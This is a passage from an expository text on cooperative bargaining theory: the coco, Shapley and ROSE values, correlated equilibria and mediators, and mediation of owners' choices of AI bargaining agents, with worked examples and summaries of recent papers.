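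The coco value also counts outside offers that a player would never accept. Suppose a manufacturer can make an item for $20, and a distributor can sell it for $100. If the manufacturer could sell it elsewhere for $50, the coco value gives the manufacturer $55 of the $80 surplus. In the alternating-offers model with impatient players, this outside offer would make no difference, because its $30 profit is less than half the surplus.

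### Why the axioms reward the attack

Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One concerns private information, and the other five are enough when the players know everything about the game. The rule must be efficient, and adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to what that player gets. Adding an action that duplicates a mixture of existing actions must not change what either player gets. Payoff dominance requires that a player who gets more than the other at every outcome does not end up with less. Action monotonicity requires that having more actions never makes a player worse off.

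To show that these axioms force (7, 1) in the attack example, we first subtract 7 from Row's payoffs and 1 from Column's. Working then gives (−3, 3) and attacking gives (−6, −6). The largest total is now 0, and we need to show that each player gets 0.

We first give Column a new action that makes both payoffs 0, whatever Row does. This action cannot hurt Column, and the largest total is still 0, so it cannot help Row. We then remove Row's option to work, which also cannot help Row. In the remaining game, Row attacks, and the two players' payoffs are equal at every outcome. By payoff dominance, Row gets at least as much as Column (the axiom requires a strict lead, but we can give Row an arbitrarily small one). They share a total of 0, so Row gets at least 0. Neither change helped Row, so Row also gets at least 0 in the original game. A similar argument, in which we give the new action to Row,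 shows that Column gets at least 0 too.

The step to question is the removal of Row's option to work. If Row could only attack, Column might reasonably pay to avoid the attack, just as people pay for protection from floods. But action monotonicity requires Column to pay as much when Row could choose to work instead.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value is (3, 3), so one neighbour waters and the other pays them 2. Suppose Column's sprinkler breaks, so that only Row can water. Without payments, Row would water the lawn to get 1, and Column would get 5. If a bargaining rule accepted this result, each neighbour would want to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value remains (3, 3), because Row can threaten not to water.

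Kalai and Kalai's coco value ignores some threats. If Row can choose between payoffs of (2, 2) and (2, 0), Row can hurt Column without losing anything, and the coco value is (3, 1). If Row would instead lose more than Column under the second option, the coco value is (2, 2). Kalai and Kalai call only the first threat credible. Their test is weaker than asking whether Row would want to carry out the threat. It still counts the attack in which Row loses 3 as credible, because Column would lose more.

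An older, even less strict approach calculates separately what each player can guarantee alone and splits the rest equally. In the attack example, Row can guarantee 4 and Column only −5, so Row gets 8.5 and Column gets −0.5. This method counts the full harm to Column without deducting what Row would lose by attacking.

### The Shapley value

With more than two players, a rule has to take account of what each group could do. The Shapley value is the standard way to divide money among the members of a group when we know how much every smaller group could earn. Imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order, each receiving the amount by which their arrival increases what the players present can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders. It is

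φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of players, v(S) is what group S can earn, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the three-player majority game, any two players can take the whole unit of money. If the players join one at a time, the second to join raises the group's earnings from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each player is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Any two players could still break away from this division.

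In the glove game, the owner of the only right glove adds 1 unless they arrive first, so their Shapley value is 2/3. Each owner of a left glove gets 1/6. In the core, the owner of the right glove gets everything.

The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes everything the players earn, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives the same result whether the players divide the earnings of two projects separately or together. For two players, it gives each what they could earn alone plus half the surplus from cooperating, which is Nash's solution when utility is transferable.

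The formula takes v(S) as given, but in many games a group's earnings depend on what everyone else does. We can see how to include threats by rearranging the sum so that it compares each group with its opponents:

φᵢ = Σ (|S| − 1)!(n − |S|)!/n! × [v(S) − v(everyone else)],

where the sum now runs over the groups that do contain i. To extend the coco value to any number of players, we replace the difference in brackets with the value of a zero-sum game in which group S tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the total payoff of everyone else. With two players, this reduces to Kalai and Kalai's formula.

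### Harsanyi's unification

Harsanyi published a solution in 1963 that also works when players cannot pay each other. Kalai and Kalai note that his solution is the same as theirs for two players with transferable utility.

The method starts from a point on the Pareto frontier and sets an exchange rate between the players' utilities there. If Column loses 3 units of utility for each unit Row gains from a small move along the frontier, then one unit of Row's utility is worth three of Column's. We use this rate to convert all the payoffs in the game into a common currency, calculate the coco value as if the players could pay each other in it, and convert the result back. If the result is the starting point, that point is a solution. Otherwise, reaching the result would require a payment that the players cannot make.

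We can apply this to an earlier example, in which Row and Column divide 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Row's utility is the square root of Row's share, and Column's utility is Column's share. At an equal split, Row's utility is 7.07, and the exchange rate is 14.14, meaning that each extra unit of Row's utility reduces Column's by 14.14. Converted to Column's units at this rate, Row has 100 and Column has 50. The coco value would give each of them 75, so an equal split is not a solution. If Row instead gets 33⅓, Row's utility is 5.77 and the exchange rate is 11.55. Both players then have 66.67 in Column's units, so no payment is due. Nash's rule selects the same division.

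The same happens in any bargaining problem with a fixed fallback point. The product of the gains is largest where the two gains are equal at the local exchange rate, so Harsanyi's construction gives Nash's solution. If the players can pay each other, the exchange rate is 1 everywhere and the construction gives the coco value. If, in addition, each group's earnings don't depend on what the others do, it gives the Shapley value. With more than two players, Harsanyi also applies the same principle, at the same exchange rates, to how every smaller group divides its payoffs.

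The slides of *Decentralized multilateral bargaining* list two solutions besides his for games in which groups can make partial agreements but players cannot transfer utility. They are a 1969 extension of the Shapley value and the "consistent value" from 1989 and 1992.

*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) splits bargaining solutions into parts, the way Kalai and Kalai split games, and bases an axiom on this split. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies this coco axiom and doesn't depend on the units of utility. This gives Nash's solution a further justification, but it doesn't settle whether the fallback point should include threats.

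### Starting from what players would do anyway

A simple way to stop rewarding threats would be to set the fallback at the payoffs the players would get if each looked after their own interests. In the attack example, Row would work, so the fallback would be (4, 4). But a game can have several equilibria, and the players may disagree about which one to use as the fallback.

This approach can also make the result very sensitive to small changes in payoffs. Suppose attacking gives Row 3.99 and Column −5. Row prefers to work, so each player gets 4. If attacking gives Row 4.01 instead, Row prefers to attack, and the fallback becomes (4.01, −5). Splitting the surplus equally would then give Row about 8.5 and Column about −0.5, so a 0.02 increase in Row's payoff from attacking would raise Row's final payoff by about 4.5.

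The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, avoids this jump. When only Row can act, Row gets the most Row could earn without any payment, and Column gets the rest of the largest possible total payoff. In the attack example, the result is (4, 4) when Row would earn 1 by attacking and (4.01, 3.99) when Row would earn 4.01. Column compensates Row for giving up a profitable attack, but does not pay for the harm Row could have done.

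When both players can act, the method considers what would happen if one player had the initiative, and then if the other did. The player with the initiative commits to a strategy and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that maximises their combined payoff. The other player can then propose something better, provided the player with the initiative gets at least as much as before. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders.

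In the hot-dog example, if Row has the initiative, Row goes to the beach. Column would earn $100 by going there too, but would go to the airport if Row paid $20, which would leave Row with $80. Column can then propose that they swap places, which raises their total to $240. Row still gets $80, and Column gets $160. If Column has the initiative, Column goes to the beach and pays Row $10 to go to the airport, so Row gets $50 and Column gets $190. Averaging the two cases gives Row $65 and Column $175.

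| Game | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works or attacks** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |
| **Hot-dog sellers** | 95, 145 | 65, 175 |
| **Shared lawn, both sprinklers work** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Shared lawn, Column's sprinkler is broken** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |

The ROSE value does not satisfy action monotonicity, so a player can gain by losing an action. In the last two rows, Column gains 2 by losing the ability to water the lawn, so both neighbours have a reason to break their sprinklers, as Kalai and Kalai feared. The benefit is that a player gains nothing from a weapon that can destroy any amount of the other's payoff, whatever the other does. Such a weapon reduces the total payoff and the victim's best payoff by the same amount, so it does not increase the surplus its owner can extract.

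With more than two players, the method averages over every order in which they could have the initiative. It guarantees each player at least as much as they could secure alone. Inserting the two-player ROSE values into Shapley's formula would not guarantee this.

### What the ROSE value guarantees

When the players cannot pay each other, the ROSE value, like Harsanyi's solution, uses an invented currency. For a given point on the frontier, let M be the players' total payoff, and let m₁ and m₂ be the most that Row and Column could each get without pushing the other below the fallback, all measured in that point's currency. The point is a ROSE solution if Row's payoff is as far below m₁ as Column's is below m₂, which means that Row gets (M + m₁ − m₂)/2.

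Each player then does at least as well as under a random dictator, where a coin toss decides which player chooses the outcome, subject to the other's right to walk away. If Row wins the toss, Row gets m₁. If Column wins, Column gets m₂, leaving Row at most M − m₂. Row's expected payoff from the toss is therefore at most (M + m₁ − m₂)/2.

Nash's rule does not offer this guarantee. In the broccoli example, where Abe is full after two thirds of the serving, the coin toss would give Abe a third of the serving on average and Bea two thirds. The ROSE value also gives Abe a third and Bea two thirds, but Nash's rule gives Bea only half.

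A game may have several ROSE solutions. Suppose the fallback is (0, 0) and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 1). The corner at (0.9, 0.9) is a solution, but so are (0.5, 0.94) and (0.94, 0.5), and the players rank the three differently. They could bargain again over which one to use, and repeat this if necessary, but nobody has worked out in detail what the fallback would be in each new round. Nobody has proved that a ROSE solution always exists when players can't make payments, either.

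The protection against threats is also incomplete. Suppose Row and Column divide 100 with fallbacks of 20 and 40, and cannot make any other payments. The ROSE value and Nash's rule both give Row 40. If Row finds a way to lower Column's fallback to 0 with a punishment that applies only when the talks fail, both rules give Row 60. The ROSE value does limit Row's gain from larger threats. If Column's fallback drops to −50, Row gets 85 under Nash's rule but still gets 60 under the ROSE value, because Row could already ask for the whole 100 when Column's fallback was 0 and can't ask for more. The gap is still serious because real threats usually apply only if the other side refuses.

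Some critics also think the ROSE value ignores too much. A rule that makes threats worthless can also take away a seller's ability to charge for something useful. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either sell it to the only customer or throw it away. The baker would get nothing from throwing it away, so the ROSE value gives the customer the whole benefit of the sale, apart from perhaps a cent, whereas the coco value would split the benefit equally. A baker who foresees the ROSE split will not bake without a contract.

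### Should a credible threat count?

The main argument for counting threats is that they are part of the players' situation. If Row can commit to attacking, Row has no reason to accept a rule that gives only 4 when the threat could bring in 7. A player who ignores the threat may suffer the attack. On this view, much of our discomfort with the coco value comes from things that the payoffs should already include, such as sympathy for the victim, or from existing laws and customs, which are the results of earlier bargains.

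Kalai and Kalai add that either player can gain by committing first. When only Row's sprinkler works, Column can walk away and expect Row to water the lawn without payment. But Row can walk away first, leaving a gardener with irrevocable orders to water only if Column pays 4. Column would then do better to pay, and the payoffs would be (5, 1) instead of (1, 5). The coco value of (3, 3) is halfway between the two, and an arbitrator could reasonably choose it without favouring whoever commits first.

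The case against counting threats is that many are made only because the threatener expects the victim to give in. Row would rather work than attack, so Row has no reason to threaten someone who is known never to pay. Row gets 4 without a threat. If Row commits to one, Row gets 7 if Column gives in and 1 if Column refuses. Committing is worthwhile only if Column gives in at least half the time, and a rule that tells Column to pay makes that more likely.

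Such a rule also encourages players to acquire the means to harm each other. In the attack example, Row would spend up to 3 to gain the ability to attack, and Column would spend up to 3 to prevent it. The coco value is efficient once the game begins, but by then the players may have wasted much of what they could have shared.

The payoffs alone don't determine which threats are legitimate. Kalai and Kalai point out that if Row owned the lawn and Column merely enjoyed looking at it, it might seem unfair for Row to demand payment for watering it, even though the payoffs would be the same as in the shared-lawn example. People judge the two cases differently because they think the neighbours owe each other different things in each case.

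The answer also depends on what the rule is for. A rule for predicting how two parties will bargain should count any threat they can commit to. An arbitrator or a developer of negotiating software, who designs a rule for others to follow, also has to consider which threats the rule will encourage. This strengthens the case against rewarding an attack like Row's, although a designer who adopts the ROSE value instead has to accept that some players will gain by disabling themselves.

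## Correlated equilibrium and mediators

The concert-goers' coin toss works without a contract because each friend does best to follow the coin if the other does too. In 1974 Robert Aumann turned this idea into a general solution concept. A mediator randomly picks a combination of actions, using probabilities the players know, and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow their recommendation when the others follow theirs. The mediator can be a person, a program or a traffic light, and doesn't need the power to pay or punish anyone.

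### The definition

Suppose the mediator recommends action a to Row and action b to Column with probability p(a, b). Row's condition is that, for every action a the mediator might recommend and every alternative a′,

Σ p(a, b) × [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over Column's possible actions b. Column's condition has the same form. The bracket is what Row gains by obeying instead of switching to a′ when Column plays b. The sum covers only the cases in which Row hears a, weighted by how likely each one is. So the inequality means that obeying is at least as good as switching on average, given what the recommendation reveals about Column.

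Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, so a recommendation would give Row no information about what Column will do. The other correlated equilibria rely on recommendations that do give such information.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare.

| | Column: yield | Column: dare |
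|---|---|---|
| **Row: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver dares and the other yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each yields with probability 2/3. A driver then expects 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 from yielding and 2/3 × 7 = 14/3 from daring. The expected total is 9.33, even though the drivers crash one time in nine. Both drivers yielding gives the largest total, 12, but either driver could then gain 1 by daring instead.

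Let y be the probability that the mediator tells both to yield, r that it tells only Row to dare, c that it tells only Column to dare, and x that it tells both to dare. When Row hears "yield", obeying is worth 6y + 2c and daring is worth 7y (before dividing both by the probability of that instruction), so Row obeys if y ≤ 2c. When Row hears "dare", obeying is worth 7r and yielding is worth 6r + 2x, so Row obeys if r ≥ 2x. Column's conditions are y ≤ 2r and c ≥ 2x.

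Adding the two conditions on y gives y ≤ r + c. The total payoff is 12y + 9(r + c), which we can rewrite as

10.5(y + r + c) + 1.5(y − r − c).

The first bracket is at most 1 and the second is at most 0, so no correlated equilibrium has a total above 10.5. The mediator reaches that total with y = 1/2, r = c = 1/4 and x = 0, which gives each driver 5.25.

| | Row | Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
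| **Pure equilibrium (Row dares)** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 4.67 | 4.67 | 9.33 |
| **Best correlated equilibrium** | 5.25 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| **Both yield** | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The binding constraint is the one on a driver who hears "yield". With these probabilities, Row, on hearing "yield", knows that Column will yield with probability 2/3, which makes yielding and daring equally good for Row. If the mediator told both to yield any more often, Row would be more confident that Column would yield, and would dare. No correlated equilibrium reaches (6, 6) with certainty, because the mediator has to tell one driver to dare often enough that the other is willing to yield when told to.

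The recommendations also have to be private. If the drivers could see each other's, each would want to dare whenever the mediator told both to yield. With a public signal, they can only coordinate on which Nash equilibrium to play, so their total payoff is at most 9.33 on average. The same limit applies if they tell each other their recommendations before acting.

### When advice cannot help

Correlation cannot produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the mediator tells both players to cooperate with probability y, and tells Row to cooperate while Column defects with probability c. When Row is told to cooperate, obeying is worth 3y and defecting is worth 5y + c. Defecting is therefore better unless y and c are both 0, in which case Row is never told to cooperate. The same is true for Column, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. The argument rules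 out any strictly dominated action, because information about the other player cannot make an action worth taking if some alternative is better whatever the other player does.

A more powerful mediator can act for the players instead of advising them. Each player chooses whether to delegate their decision to the mediator, whose action depends on who has delegated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out, so both delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because a player who delegates alone defects, as they would have done anyway.

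In Chicken, a mediator of this kind can yield for both drivers if both delegate, and dare on behalf of a driver who delegates alone. A driver who stays out while the other delegates then gets at most 2, compared with 6 if both delegate, so the drivers can reach (6, 6). This works because the mediator, unlike an adviser, can commit to an action that depends on whether the other player delegates.

### A set rather than a choice

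Chicken has infinitely many correlated equilibria, and some are worse than having no mediator. Suppose the mediator tells only Row to dare with probability 2/5, only Column with probability 2/5, and both with probability 1/5. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other will dare, and does best to yield. A driver who hears "dare" expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, and gains nothing by disobeying. Both therefore follow the advice, and each expects 3.6, for a total of 7.2, which is lower than at any Nash equilibrium.

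Someone therefore has to choose among the correlated equilibria, and can use a bargaining solution to do so. The conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so a lottery between two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The set of correlated equilibrium payoffs is therefore convex, as the bargaining solutions require. If a crash is the fallback, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules all select (5.25, 5.25) in Chicken, because the game is symmetric. In asymmetric games, they can select different payoffs.

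*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, June 2026) compared the four rules on a problem of this kind. Two travellers cross the same map, each trying to reach their own destination as early as possible. Some points have a task, such as opening a gate, that takes less time if both are present. A traveller may have to wait for the other to arrive, and can leave as soon as the partnership stops being useful.

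That freedom to leave restricts which joint routes are stable. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, and that in any equilibrium with cooperation the travellers meet once, travel together and then part for good. Some of these equilibria are inefficient. In one example, both travellers would arrive sooner on the direct route, but it passes a point where one of them would leave early. The other will not take that route, so both make a detour.

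A map can have several equilibria that favour different travellers. Shedlezki and Agmon measure each traveller's utility as the time saved compared with travelling alone, and use separate travel as the fallback. They apply the four rules to lotteries over the equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both travellers. The chosen lottery never has to include more than two of these equilibria. Both travellers see the lottery's result, and neither gains by ignoring it.

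They tested the rules on grid maps from a standard collection. In their main setting, cooperation was possible at 70 per cent of points, and a lone traveller took about ten times as long there as a pair. The table gives the average total travel time in cases with more than one equilibrium, as a multiple of the shortest total a planner controlling both travellers could achieve.

| | Main setting | Shortest journeys |
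|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 1.016 | 1.031 |
| **Nash** | 1.017 | 1.066 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 1.035 | 1.076 |
| **Egalitarian** | 1.040 | 1.104 |
| **Worst equilibrium** | 1.112 | 1.150 |
| **Travelling separately** | 2.732 | 1.737 |

In the main setting, the travellers needed about 40 per cent of the time they would have taken alone, whichever rule they used. Agreeing on a rule therefore mattered far more than the choice of rule. Results varied more between rules on the shortest journeys, although at most a quarter of those maps had more than one equilibrium.

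Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can adopt a shared objective, such as the smallest total time, without giving up much individually. Their averages do not quite establish this, because they combine both travellers' results over randomly generated maps, so a large gain for one traveller would cancel out an equal loss for the other. A traveller whose journeys regularly make them lose out under the utilitarian rule could still have a good reason to object to it.

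The study also considers only lotteries over pure equilibria, which leaves out most correlated equilibria. In Chicken, such lotteries would give a total of 9 instead of 10.5. Private recommendations might shorten some of the journeys further by making a traveller unsure whether the other will be waiting at the next gate.

### Computing a correlated equilibrium

If we know the payoffs of a small game, we can find the correlated equilibrium with the largest sum of gains by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and the constraints are the obedience conditions. For two players with 13 actions each, there are 169 probabilities and 312 conditions, and a laptop can solve the program in well under a second. Maximising the product of the two players' gains instead is only slightly harder.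 By contrast, nobody knows a fast general method for finding even one Nash equilibrium.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Thirty players with two actions each have over a billion joint actions, so even writing down the linear program is impractical unless the game has structure that shortens it.

Games with several moves grow in the same way. A complete plan specifies a player's choice at every decision they might face, so a player with 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million plans, and two such players have about a trillion pairs of plans. Instead of announcing whole plans, a mediator can give each recommendation only when the player reaches that decision, and stop advising anyone who disobeys. Players then also learn less in advance, which makes it easier to keep them obedient.

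The structure of a game sometimes leaves few candidate equilibria to check. In the travel problem, m meeting points allow up to 2ᵐ patterns of cooperation. But in equilibrium the travellers cooperate over a single stretch, so Shedlezki and Agmon need to consider at most one cooperative equilibrium for each point where the travellers might part. With 20 meeting points, this reduces about a million patterns to at most 20 candidates. The result is specific to their game, in which two travellers choose their full routes before setting off.

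### What learners converge to

Players can also reach equilibria of this kind without a mediator, by learning from repeated play. One common measure of learning is regret, the difference between what a player would have earned by using the best single action in every round and what they actually earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret falls to zero, whatever the other players do.

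If every player learns in this way, the record of joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation, and a player who opts out must choose one action and stick to it. This requirement is weaker than Aumann's, which lets the player hear the recommendation and then disobey.

The two definitions coincide when each player has two actions, as in Chicken, but they can differ with three. Suppose that in the concert game Row can get to Bach by bus or by a taxi that costs 1 more. A coin toss sends Row either to Bach by taxi or to Stravinsky by bus, and Column goes to the same concert.

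| Row's policy | At Bach | At Stravinsky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the coin** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Always Bach by bus** | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Always Stravinsky** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Always Bach by taxi** | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The table's columns give Row's payoff when Column goes to Bach and when Column goes to Stravinsky. Row and Column each do better by following the coin than by taking any fixed action, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But Row wastes the taxi fare every time they go to Bach. In a correlated equilibrium Row would never take the taxi, because the bus is always better.

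Garrido-Merchán points out that researchers often say that no-regret learners trained against each other reach correlated equilibria, when the guarantee covers only coarse correlated equilibria. The stronger guarantee requires each learner to check, for every action it has used, whether it would have done better by replacing that action with some other one each time.

Neither kind of learning guarantees a good equilibrium. Both guarantee only that the record of play gets close to the set of equilibria, and in Chicken the total payoff within that set ranges from 7.2 to 10.5. Learners still need a rule for selecting a particular equilibrium.

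### Mediators that do not know the payoffs

A navigation app can recommend routes without knowing how much each driver dislikes delay. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such a mediator can learn by watching who follows its advice. The mediator knows which actions are available but not the players' payoffs. In each round, it announces the probabilities of its recommendations, makes them privately and sees what everyone does.

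In Chicken, a mediator can learn about Row's payoffs from whether Row obeys. Row obeys "yield" only if the expected loss from a crash outweighs the expected gain from daring while Column yields. Suppose the mediator tells both players to yield three times as often as it tells Row to yield and Column to dare. If Row disobeys when told to yield, the mediator learns that Row's loss from a crash is at most three times its gain from daring successfully. If the mediator then makes the two cases equally likely and Row obeys, it learns that the loss is at least as large as the gain. By repeatedly testing a ratio between the current bounds, it can close in on the true ratio of 2. The general method of Alanqary and colleagues also narrows the range of possible payoffs with each response, but for all players and actions together.

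How much the mediator learns depends on how players disobey. If they always switch to the best alternative, the mediator cannot tell some strategically different games apart. If they sometimes switch to other alternatives that would also help them, the mediator can learn everything that affects their incentives. In both cases, the players' total incentive to disobey over all rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round falls towards zero.

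The bound is also proportional to the number of players times the number of joint actions. That product is 8 for Chicken but 100 billion for ten players with ten actions each, where the guarantee would be useless without further structure. The analysis also assumes that players consider only the immediate payoff from following each recommendation, expecting the others to obey. A player who realised that the mediator was learning might disobey at a loss now to get better recommendations later.

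A mediator that learns how to get players to follow its recommendations may still not know which recommendations are good for them. Suppose we subtract 4 from each driver's payoff in Chicken whenever the other driver yields.

| | Column: yield | Column: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: yield** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Row: dare** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither driver can affect their own deduction, so the gain from daring and the loss from crashing are the same as before. Both games have the same correlated equilibria, and Alanqary and colleagues treat them as equivalent. But the lottery that was best in the original game now gives a total of 4.5, while tossing a coin to decide who dares gives 5. The mediator cannot tell which of the two games it is in by watching who obeys. To apply any of the four bargaining rules, it would need another way to find out how much the players value the outcomes, such as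 asking them.

### Mediating the choice of AI agents

In these examples the mediator advises the players during the game. In May 2026, Madmon and Tennenholtz argued in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that mediators should also intervene earlier, when people choose which AI agents will act for them. Each owner picks a model, its instructions and its tools, and the result depends on what the other owners pick, so the owners are already playing a game before their agents meet.

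Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two firms deploy bargaining agents. Each firm can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Whatever the other firm does, the first does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each then gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used expensive models and the second firm didn't use the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

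Advice cannot help these firms, for the same reason it cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A platform that controls which tools are available could instead ban the tool. Both firms would then choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm would be slightly worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest elsewhere that mediators could be required to leave nobody worse off, a condition this ban would fail.

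Promised payments are more flexible than bans, and they can cost nothing. Suppose two owners must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. They get (5, 3) if both choose language, (3, 5) if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if they choose differently. A mediator can promise 8 to any owner who chooses language when the other does not. Choosing language is now best for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. The promise costs nothing here because (5, 3) is already an equilibrium. To get both drivers to yield in Chicken, the mediator would have to pay each at least 1.

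The payment scheme also settles the dispute in favour of the first owner. A correlated recommendation that names each format half the time gives each owner 4 on average, for the same total of 8.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then apply their ideas to data from GLEE, a collection of economic games between language models. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them by alternating offers. The payoffs are averages over many versions of the game, with different discount factors, time limits and information. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with payoffs of about 0.047 and 0.026.

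| | Total payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0.073 | |
| **Gemini models only, with one excluded** | 0.082 | +11% |
| **Recommendations with vouchers** | 0.095 | +30% |
| **Recommendations with vouchers, minus their cost** | 0.088 | +20% |

In the second row, the platform restricts both owners to Google's Gemini models. Madmon and Tennenholtz also had to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash, because allowing it creates another equilibrium whose total is lower than it would be without a mediator. The improvement therefore depends on the platform knowing the payoffs well enough to exclude the right models. A platform that restricted the owners to one company's models for its own convenience could easily make them worse off.

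In the last two rows, the platform recommends a pair of models at random and gives the owners vouchers, such as discounts on computing, if both follow the recommendation. Subtracting the vouchers' average value of about 0.007, as the platform's objective does, reduces the gain from 30 to 20 per cent. Madmon and Tennenholtz do not report how much the recommendations would achieve without vouchers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correlation.

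These results are calculations of what rational owners would choose, with no real owners involved. They assume the average payoffs are exact, although a small error in one could change which pair of models is an equilibrium. The models are also old, and a platform would have to remeasure the payoffs whenever a new model came out. Still, the example shows that owners who each choose the best agent for themselves can end up with a poor combination, and that the size of the loss can depend on which models are available.

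Madmon and Tennenholtz consider the objection that markets may correct such failures on their own, and that intervention may discourage useful experiments. They reply that mediation is not always necessary and that researchers should work out how to recognise when it is. They also accept that a mediator can harm people outside the game, such as the developers of a tool it discourages players from using, and propose adding those people to the model as players.

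### Who controls the mediator

Obedience is poor evidence that a mediator is fair. In Chicken, a mediator that always tells Row to dare and Column to yield gives Row 7 and Column 2, and neither gains by disobeying. Whoever runs the mediator can therefore choose which player gets the higher payoff, or sell that advantage. The players may also find it hard to check whether the mediator is drawing recommendations with the right probabilities. In the best correlated equilibrium, each player should hear "yield" three quarters of the time, so a cheated player would need a long record of recommendations to be confident of the cheating.

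A mediator that knows more than the players can also influence them by choosing what to tell them. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, developers tune their agents to match the tastes of a platform's users, but only the platform knows those tastes. The platform wants the agents to suit the users but also to differ from one another. Its best policy is to give each developer a partly random recommendation, with the randomness arranged so that the developers' errors offset each other.

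With two developers and a moderate preference for variety (a weight of 1 in the paper's formula), each developer loses 0.125 on average by following the recommendation. Both follow it because a developer who knew nothing about the users would lose 0.5. They would lose nothing if the platform told them the truth, but the platform has a reason to blur its recommendations. By its own measure, it gets 0.5625 from blurring them and 0.5 from telling the truth.

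The conflict of interest is more direct when the mediator also sells what it recommends. A company that hosts negotiations and supplies the models could restrict players to its own products and claim that this improves everyone's results. Publishing the probabilities behind the recommendations and letting outsiders audit the random draws would expose some kinds of favouritism. It would not settle which correlated equilibrium the mediator should aim for, and the players' interests conflict over that choice.

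### When some players ignore it

Aumann's definition assumes that each player expects the others to obey. The best correlated equilibrium of Chicken can break down if a player has even slight doubt about this. If Row sees any chance that Column will ignore the mediator and always yield, then Row, on hearing "yield", thinks Column will yield with probability above 2/3 and does better to dare.

A mediator can make its arrangement more robust to a driver who ignores its advice by accepting a lower expected payoff. Suppose it gives equal probability to both yielding, only Row daring and only Column daring. Each driver then expects 5 instead of 5.25. But on hearing "yield", Row now thinks an obedient Column is equally likely to yield or dare, so Row continues to obey unless the chance that Column always yields is above 1/3. The arrangement also tolerates a chance of up to 1/3 that Column always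 dares, because the gain from daring against an obedient partner is large enough to justify the risk of a crash.

Mediators with more power are vulnerable in different ways. In the message format example, if one owner chooses the structured format by mistake, the mediator has to pay the other owner 8, so it must have the money available even though it expects never to spend it. Under the voucher scheme, if one owner refuses a recommendation, the other owner loses their voucher too. The mediator that acts for the players is safe to use in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken. If Row delegates to the mediator and Column doesn't delegate and dares, the mediator dares too, and both drivers crash.

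## Private information and misreported preferences

The bargaining rules in the earlier sections take the players' utilities as known. An arbitrator or mediator usually has to ask the players for them, and players who understand the rule may gain by lying.

### Hiding a dislike of risk

In the earlier example, where Row has square-root utility and Column is risk-neutral, Nash's rule gives Row a third of the money. If Row passed as risk-neutral, the problem would look symmetric and Row would get half. Row also has an incentive to misreport under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives Row 38 per cent of the money for reporting honestly and half for passing as risk-neutral.

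Column could go further and claim to enjoy gambling. If Column claimed a utility equal to the square of their share and Row claimed to be risk-neutral, Nash's rule would give Column 2/3 of the money. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reviews the case where nobody would believe a claim to enjoy gambling, so risk neutrality is the boldest claim available. Under Nash's rule, each player then does best to claim risk neutrality whatever the other claims, and they split the money equally. With a single good, lying wastes none of it, but the split no longer depends on how the players actually feel about risk.

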